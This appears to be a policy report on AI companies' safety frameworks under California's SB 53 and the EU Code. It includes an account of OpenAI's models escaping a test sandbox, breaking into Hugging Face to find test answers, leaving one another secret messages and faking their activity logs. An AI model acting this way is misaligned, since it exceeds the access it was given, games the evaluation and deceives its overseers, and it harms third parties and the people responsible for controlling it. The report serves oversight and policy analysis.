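The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms reflect what companies do more closely than any framework can. They combine results on public benchmarks of model safety, including how models respond to harmful requests, with each company's record on incidents, privacy and military use. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the benchmarks. Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected, and DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the rest.

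The grades in the last column of the table above do not match the framework column very well. Alibaba and Z.ai, which have no frameworks, each got a C-. Meta, which has a new and longer one, got a D-, and xAI got an F. This order would be strange if publishing a framework reliably went with better safeguards.

That is suggestive, but the grade mixes too many things to be conclusive. Meta lost marks over child safety, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and one reviewer dismissed a pass on the benchmarks as "basic functionality". None of this measures whether a determined person could get a model's help with a pathogen.

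The best way to measure how much a model helps a novice is an uplift trial, which compares how far one group gets with the model and another gets with only ordinary tools. The index found that no company had run one on the flagship model that the index graded. It also found almost no genuinely independent review of the companies' own safety tests. Reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and xAI a D-, citing "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. xAI is therefore far behind the leaders in testing as well as on paper, though the leaders' own evidence has gaps.

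xAI's worst recorded failure lies outside the state laws' framework duties altogether. The reviewers failed the company on current harms largely because of reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a mass scale. Other laws cover that. But a safety framework under SB 53 has to address only catastrophic risks, so xAI could have complied perfectly throughout.

### Developers the laws miss

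Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, so it probably leaves out at least four of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. The law can't raise the standards of companies it doesn't cover, and those left out are likely to include some of the weakest. Magic, Naver and Cohere, which scored between 8% and 11%, are much less prominent as makers of frontier models than the five companies Brookings named.

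The larger gap concerns developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are out, the developer loses the most valuable safeguards, those that run on its own servers, and can't filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Meta acknowledges in its framework that an attacker can retrain a downloaded model to change its behaviour.

A developer of open models can avoid SB 53's requirement to write a safety framework by staying below either the computing threshold or the revenue threshold, and giving a model away tends to keep revenue down. So a small company could release a model nearly as capable as the leaders' without writing a framework, and most people might first hear about the model's safeguards after someone had removed them.

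Revenue does not explain every absence. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and the revenue test counts affiliates, so it is well over the threshold. Its case depends on how much computation it used and whether a California official could realistically enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, published by a research institute under China's industry ministry, to assess how people might abuse frontier systems and to set "realistic safety risk baselines". One of the index's reviewers called commitments of this kind generic. Shanghai and Shenzhen also have compulsory local rules, but according to the index, these do not directly apply to the three companies.

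Mistral differs because it has signed the EU Code. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the AI Office should have a framework that the public has not seen. The index may therefore have given Mistral an F because its framework is secret, not because it has none. Outsiders have no evidence for judging whether the Code has raised Mistral's standards.

### Which changes came from the laws

The leaders' safeguards mostly predate the laws. After one of its releases in early 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next model stronger protections, partly to get practice at running them. It switched them on for Claude Opus 4 two months before Senator Wiener turned SB 53 into a bill about frameworks, so a fine from California did not prompt them. The protections included classifiers that check conversations as they happen, a more powerful second set that looks for attempts to get round the first,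 and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

The wording of a company's documents tends to give some clues about whether it has been responding to SB 53 or the EU Code, because their provisions differ.

In August 2025 xAI set the human toll of a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths. By December it had adopted California's definition, which uses a lower figure of 50, as does Anthropic's compliance framework. This change clearly came from the law, but it affected what the companies count as a catastrophe, not what they do to prevent one.

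Anthropic and xAI have both added harmful manipulation to their frameworks, which suggests EU influence, because the EU Code requires signatories to cover that risk and SB 53 does not mention it. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) lists the dangers in the first version of that framework, and manipulation is not among them. Anthropic had added it by March 2026. xAI added it in June, with a footnote crediting the Code. Both companies had signed the Code's safety chapter.

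Meta, which refused to sign the Code, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control in its April 2026 framework, but not manipulation. This is consistent with Meta writing for California rather than Europe. Meta is the most promising example of SB 53 raising the floor, because its framework improved three months after the law took effect and the Code is a less likely explanation. But SB 53 did not require most of what Meta added, and Meta may have had more to write about as its models became more capable.

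Developers faced stronger pressures than a $1 million fine. In June 2026 the federal government was restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so any developer revising its safety documents had good reason to think about Washington first. xAI published its version, with a new emphasis on hacking, on 30 June, during this period and a month before the EU's enforcement powers took effect.

xAI's contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, brought pressure in both directions on safety. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded details of Grok's access to classified networks, citing dangerous advice it had given. But in January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's network and promised AI "without ideological constraints" on lawful military uses. Having the Pentagon as a customer gives xAI some commercial reason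 to promise less on safety.

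## Whether companies promise less once promises are enforceable

xAI loosened its framework six months after California made it enforceable, and the new wording resembled the document Anthropic had written for the law. Critics of SB 53 had predicted something like this. If a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, they argue, the company will promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the best test, because each has written one safety document for the law and kept a separate voluntary one.

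### The incentive in theory

The critics' argument is about incentives, and it can be made without evidence about any company. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise that outside biologists will test every new model for six weeks before release. The promise would earn some trust from customers, officials and the scientists the company wants to hire, but the company may break it in a hurried month. Breaking a voluntary promise would cause some embarrassment. Under SB 53, breaking it could also bring a fine, a lawsuit from the attorney general, and evidence for an injured person's lawyers.

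The law makes a strict promise riskier for a company without making it more rewarding. A company that was barely willing to make the promise may now drop it, or replace "will" with "may".

The fine itself is a weak reason for companies to promise less. If a company had a one-in-ten chance of breaking a promise and paying the maximum of $1 million, the expected cost would be $100,000, less than two hours' revenue for the smallest company that has to write a framework. But vague wording costs even less, and a lawyer who is paid to prevent violations has no reason to prefer strict wording.

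A company with no framework faces the opposite pressure, because it now has to write one. The easiest way is to adapt a competitor's legal document. If strict companies promise less and careless ones promise more, their documents will become more alike.

A strict company can also write a modest legal document and keep its demanding promises in a voluntary policy, where they still earn trust but carry less legal risk. Some risk remains because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could cover a voluntary policy. If a company splits its promises this way, its legal document would probably contain the fewest commitments on points where an official could catch it breaking a promise, such as deadlines, numbers and rules that stop a release.

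Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy, published in October 2024, shows why a company might want to split its promises. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months. If the deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic would have been publishing evidence of its own violation.

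### OpenAI's two documents

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It left its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 in place. In California, the new document is the framework that SB 53 requires. In the EU, it is only the public summary of a framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

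| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First biological threshold | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The same, almost word for word |
| What crossing it triggers | Misuse safeguards that meet OpenAI's "High" standard before release | Nothing specific to this threshold; "appropriate" safeguards for all risks |
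| Second biological threshold | Help for an expert in making a dangerous new threat, or automated production of one | The same, almost word for word |
| What crossing it triggers | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No halt |
| Judging a safeguard | A way to measure how well it works, and a pass mark | A general assessment of whether the safeguards are sufficient |
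| Outside testers | OpenAI "will" use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions | Not mentioned |
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
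| Manipulation of the public | Left out | Included, with no thresholds yet |

OpenAI copied the thresholds into its new document but left out what happens when a model crosses them. The two documents often differ because the laws define their subject differently, but that can't explain this omission, since both cover biological weapons and describe the dangerous abilities in the same words. One would expect this omission from a company that wanted to describe its practice without giving officials a rule to enforce. OpenAI's legal department also oversees updates to the new document.

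The gap between the two documents is smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI still promises in its legal document not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The "High" standard in its voluntary document is also loose, because the safeguards it lists are illustrations, not a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the measures against misuse "fine directions" but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI may also have promised the AI Office more in confidence, but California's attorney general can enforce only the public version.

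In some respects, the law made OpenAI promise more. The company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, but included manipulation in its legal one because the EU Code requires signatories to cover it. It also adopted California's much lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, and promised to keep the document state of the art, as the Code requires. The legal document covers more dangers than the voluntary one, but is less specific about what OpenAI will do about them.

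The companies' commitments have begun to converge, at least on paper. OpenAI uses the same wording on weighing harm and safety margins as Anthropic's and xAI's legal documents. xAI published its version a month after OpenAI, so it may have borrowed from either OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Code's vocabulary probably influenced all three.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, when its voluntary policy still contained the commitment to pause. It said this policy would continue to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

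The division resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the company had dropped from its voluntary policy by February 2026. But the voluntary policy is more specific about biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep the classifiers that screen conversations at least as robust as the first generation. It also promises to maintain access controls, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and testing by its own staff. Gallagher found no binding safeguards attached to the tiers in the legal document.

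Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass, so an auditor who checked the company against it would probably find nothing wrong. That would matter in Illinois, where annual audits begin in 2028. But she infers the motive from the result. Anthropic has a more innocent explanation, that its voluntary policy deals with threats to human survival or global stability, while the laws cover harms starting at 50 deaths. It says in a footnote that it handles the legal definitions in separate documents.

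That justifies having a second document, but does little to justify leaving the classifier promise out of it. A company that planned to keep its filters that strong could have copied the sentence across. Perhaps Anthropic's lawyers worried that "at least as robust" would be hard to prove against attackers who keep inventing new methods. That would be a sensible worry, but dropping a promise for that reason is what critics predicted companies would do.

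### Companies with a single document

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clear examples of this split, and two companies can't establish a rule for the industry. METR lists one voluntary framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but it compiled the list before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so it can't show whether these companies have since written separate legal documents. (Microsoft's voluntary framework is also called the Frontier Governance Framework, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's document of that name.)

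xAI uses the same document for both purposes and cannot keep its stricter promises elsewhere. In June 2026 it removed its two numerical limits, as the theory predicts for a company in that position. Meta points the other way. It published a more detailed framework three months after SB 53 took effect, and the expert panel raised its grade. If the fear of enforcement were strong, Meta should have written less.

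The theory can fit both companies, because Meta's earlier framework was thin enough that Meta could add detail without taking on many hard duties. But a theory that can explain either result is hard to test, and comparing two documents from the same company remains better evidence.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its precautions fell behind. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause when it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also stopped specifying the safeguards it would need two levels ahead.

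Anthropic's reason for this was that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

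The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it lists both for each dangerous ability. The two nearly match on the risk of AI helping beginners with known biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain its current protections, and it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

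The gap widens for more capable models. If a model could help a moderately funded team backed by experts make a new pathogen far worse than Covid-19, Anthropic recommends protections that would hold up against well-funded and well-staffed attackers, including security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to keep out thieves working for a state. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. In the previous version, Anthropic required the stronger security of itself.

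Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls "not hard commitments", so missing one would not break a promise. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by developing an internal method that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined at finding ways past its biological weapons filters.

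Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. They thought it more honest to openly drop a commitment to pause than to keep it and use an exception. But they pointed out that a pause would have shown that a company took the danger seriously, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

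Other readers were less forgiving, and thezvi asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't make. Such reactions could weaken companies' incentive to promise anything, because a voluntary promise earns trust only while people believe it. If customers and officials come to expect every policy to change when it becomes inconvenient, a strict one will earn a company little trust.

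### The pledge to match competitors

Version 3.0 also ties Anthropic's conduct to its rivals' in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development or release until it has one or loses its lead.
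- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's previous policy started with demanding safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals did less. Now Anthropic starts with less demanding safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its rivals do the same, or if it is well ahead.

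The second promise has a condition that is hard to satisfy, because a single competitor that could not show its models were safe would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this has happened. If the laws made the weakest developers improve and prove it, Anthropic's own policy would require it to meet the same level or a higher one. But the laws don't yet produce proof that Anthropic could use, because California accepts vague frameworks and the EU's detailed reports are confidential.

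The third promise is the most useful today because it doesn't depend on what every rival does. If Google built a filter that stopped more biological questions for the same money, Anthropic would have to try to catch up. Williams and Freund welcomed the promise as support for a "race to the top" and urged other companies to copy it.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since, most recently in July 2026, and the latest version keeps the three promises unchanged. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where those promises did not apply, which it calls a clarification. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review. In July, it stopped giving unredacted Risk Reports to every cleared employee and promised them to at least 200 people instead. It also made clear that it would not count the threshold for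 automated AI research as crossed if progress stayed constant overall, even if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work. Some of these changes strengthen the policy and others loosen it.

### Competition as the other explanation

SB 53 gave Anthropic little reason to weaken its voluntary policy, even though the company dropped that policy's pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had already written a separate document for California in December, which the attorney general can enforce more easily. SB 53's duty to explain changes probably did not apply to the voluntary policy either.

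Anthropic explained its decision by citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation suits companies because it presents a commercial decision as a necessity. Williams and Freund add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pressing harder for strong regulation. Its chief executive has since moved in that direction. Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

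The dates are better evidence than the companies' statements that competition was the main cause, because both companies had been loosening their promises before any of these laws imposed duties on them. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below.

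In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic explained that people were more likely to misuse its models by getting round the filters than by stealing the weights. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change just as the standard was about to apply, in the month it first switched on its stronger protections.

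OpenAI's record is similar. It published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with limits on release and development that depended on a model's risk level. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had originally ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, the company decided that it could release a high-risk model with appropriate precautions. This may be less of a retreat than it sounds, because a dangerous model behind good safeguards may pose only a moderate risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models adapted with further training.

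In the same revision, OpenAI added the clause that lets it lower its safeguards after another developer's release. The EU had not yet published its Code, and SB 53 was not yet a bill about frameworks. OpenAI described the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that it showed competitive pressure, not safety, was governing OpenAI's decisions.

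Competition therefore explains the retreat in the voluntary policies better than the law does. The law better explains the thin compliance documents, which neither company would have needed to write without it. OpenAI kept the consequences of crossing a threshold in its voluntary policy and dropped them only from the document that California can enforce.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it repeated its claim that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Two months later it openly dropped its best-known promise and explained why at length. The law had not required that explanation and could not have prevented the change.

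### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's voluntary rules affected its work in August 2026. The company announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Under its rules, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the model was an upcoming system called Astra. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and kept many other projects paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. This came fairly close to what OpenAI had promised, though it did not stop everything.

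The legal document would not have required any of this. It describes the same hacking ability in almost the same words but does not commit OpenAI to a halt. It covers OpenAI's released models and some internal use, but not training as such. If OpenAI had kept training Astra at full speed, California would have had no clear promise to enforce.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. Axios gave no date for the new version. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, because it had never worked out which safeguards such a model would need. If the new version defines those safeguards and keeps the halt, it will be stronger than the old one. If OpenAI replaces the halt with a general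 judgement about acceptable risk, its voluntary policy will be much closer to its legal document.

Anthropic's own pause had less to do with its promises. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, and neither its voluntary policy nor its compliance framework clearly required it to stop. It is equally free to resume releases whenever it judges that its safeguards have caught up.

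## Whether a self-written promise can be enforced

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The case could become the law's first test, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The two sides agreed on most of the facts because OpenAI had published them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

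On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could automate serious attacks, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the mark on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one of them, it completed 80% of the scenarios on a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

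At that level the framework calls for misuse safeguards. OpenAI also promised safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside the company. These are meant to address the risk that the model deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages their research. The Midas Project, the group Gallagher writes for, said OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

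OpenAI had already answered in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It said it had recently realised that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

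In the same document, OpenAI conceded nearly everything else. It checked what models had done in internal use only afterwards, and said this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment would call for. It also said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The remaining question was whether the framework required the misalignment safeguards. If it did, OpenAI had not met its own standard.

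OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that loses track of a task after an hour is less able to sabotage anything. But several outsiders who checked the text rejected that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That last point is hard to answer, because OpenAI announced its narrower reading on the day it needed it.

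The company told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the model's lack of autonomy. California's attorney general took no public action. His office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines, so the critics had no other way to pursue the question under that law.

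OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in later versions of the framework. In May it published a separate legal document, which now serves as its SB 53 framework. The document calls for "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't tie any of them to the hacking threshold. A critic making the same complaint today would have trouble finding a commitment that OpenAI had broken.

### Google's Deep Think update

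On 12 February, a week after the Codex release, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

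The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety documentation for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model.

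The inference is plausible but unproven, because companies can raise scores considerably by letting the same model spend more computing time on each answer. A reasoning score also doesn't measure danger, but Google's promise refers to performance in general, and it would be odd to call a jump from 31% to 85% immaterial.

Google may well have kept its promise. As Gallagher quotes it, the commitment is to run evaluations, so tests that Google ran privately before the launch could satisfy it. If Google ran none until the Midas Project asked, it broke the promise. An outsider can't tell which happened, but an official with a subpoena could quickly find out by asking for the dates of the tests. If Gallagher is right about the underlying model, Google also has a problem under SB 53, which requires a public report with each new model, because it published none for a week.

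### A breach that did not have to be reported

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They had apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

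Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had analyzed the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use, and found it far from clear that the law applied.

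Three of its four clauses require actual harm. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's model weights and caused an injury with them. No catastrophe had killed or injured more than 50 people or done over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but the loss-of-control clause applies only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

That leaves the clause on deception, which has several parts. All of them must be true.

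| What the clause requires | For reporting the breach | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The agents escaped their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and had not planned an attack on a real company | The breach began during a test in which OpenAI had asked the models to hack |
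| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents attacked another company without any instruction to do so | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last requirement was the hardest to meet, and they are probably right. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

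The evidence of deception also became stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but an AI company's own models attacking a third party is much rarer than an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

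Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition of a reportable incident is circular. A company doesn't owe the state a report until it has established that a model was deceptive and that the catastrophic risk has risen, yet the state wants reports in order to find out such things. Even a required report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. The company is also the first to judge whether it owes a report, and officials can't dispute that judgement if they never hear of the incident.

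Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considers his law, SB 53, strong, though he has said that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

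### Whether the models had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have halted development of the models, as its Preparedness Framework requires when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked several specialists whether the July models had reached that threshold.

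A model is Critical if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Calvin thought the breach looked "awfully like" this, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion.

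But Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute it. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the agents might not have shown that they could find the most serious kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second route depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended, which people could argue about indefinitely.

OpenAI did not say whether its models had crossed the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In August, OpenAI partly halted training because of its upcoming Astra model, a real sacrifice made under a rule that no official could have enforced. Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February. OpenAI then published its separate legal document, and in July Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

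The February dispute also resurfaced. OpenAI had said then that a model rated High needed misalignment safeguards only if it could work on its own for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, and OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind them, as High for hacking. "So where are the safeguards now", Johnston asked. OpenAI could perhaps reply that a hacking test is not large-scale internal deployment. That would be a third condition, and it would again depend on the meaning of words OpenAI had chosen.

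### The laws California used instead

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The former is a broad ban on unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the latter lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community at large.

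SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims over practices that violate another statute. But the state's main allegations don't depend on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it had robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

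In a deception claim, the state has to show that OpenAI told people one thing and did another, not that a statute required it to follow a particular document. A broken voluntary promise can therefore count as much as a broken legal one. The nuisance claim goes further because it depends on whether the testing was safe enough for the public, whatever OpenAI had promised. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company.

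The remedies are broader too. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The fine is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), so it takes 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But a practice that misled the public could involve many violations. If a court counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, the fine would be $250 million.

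OpenAI disputes these allegations. The company says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The complaint also shows how hard it is for a state to get the facts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless someone was hurt or the deception clause applied. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR and Redwood had better access, but on OpenAI's terms. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how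 well its safeguards had worked.

### The size of the fine

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in just under eight minutes. It takes in $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeated violation, in a little over 23 minutes.

It is better to compare the fine with what a company gains by breaking its promise. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue can release a model a week early by skipping a test it promised to run, and the new model raises revenue by 1%. The extra week is worth about $13 million. If the attorney general has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the omission and winning the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the gain is 130 times larger. For the two to be equal, the fine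 would have to be $130 million, or a court would have to find 130 separate violations.

The assumptions are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the answer. Gallagher reaches the same view by comparing the fine with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. SB 53's fine alone does not deter a leading developer from breaking its framework.

Supporters of the law have several replies, and none of them depends on the size of the fine.

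### Publicity

Publicity did OpenAI little harm after the Codex release, although a company accused of breaking its own safety rules has to explain itself to customers, staff and officials. OpenAI defended its interpretation and promised to rewrite the disputed sentence. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 sets such a low floor, but the argument was technical, and readers who hadn't studied the framework couldn't easily judge it.

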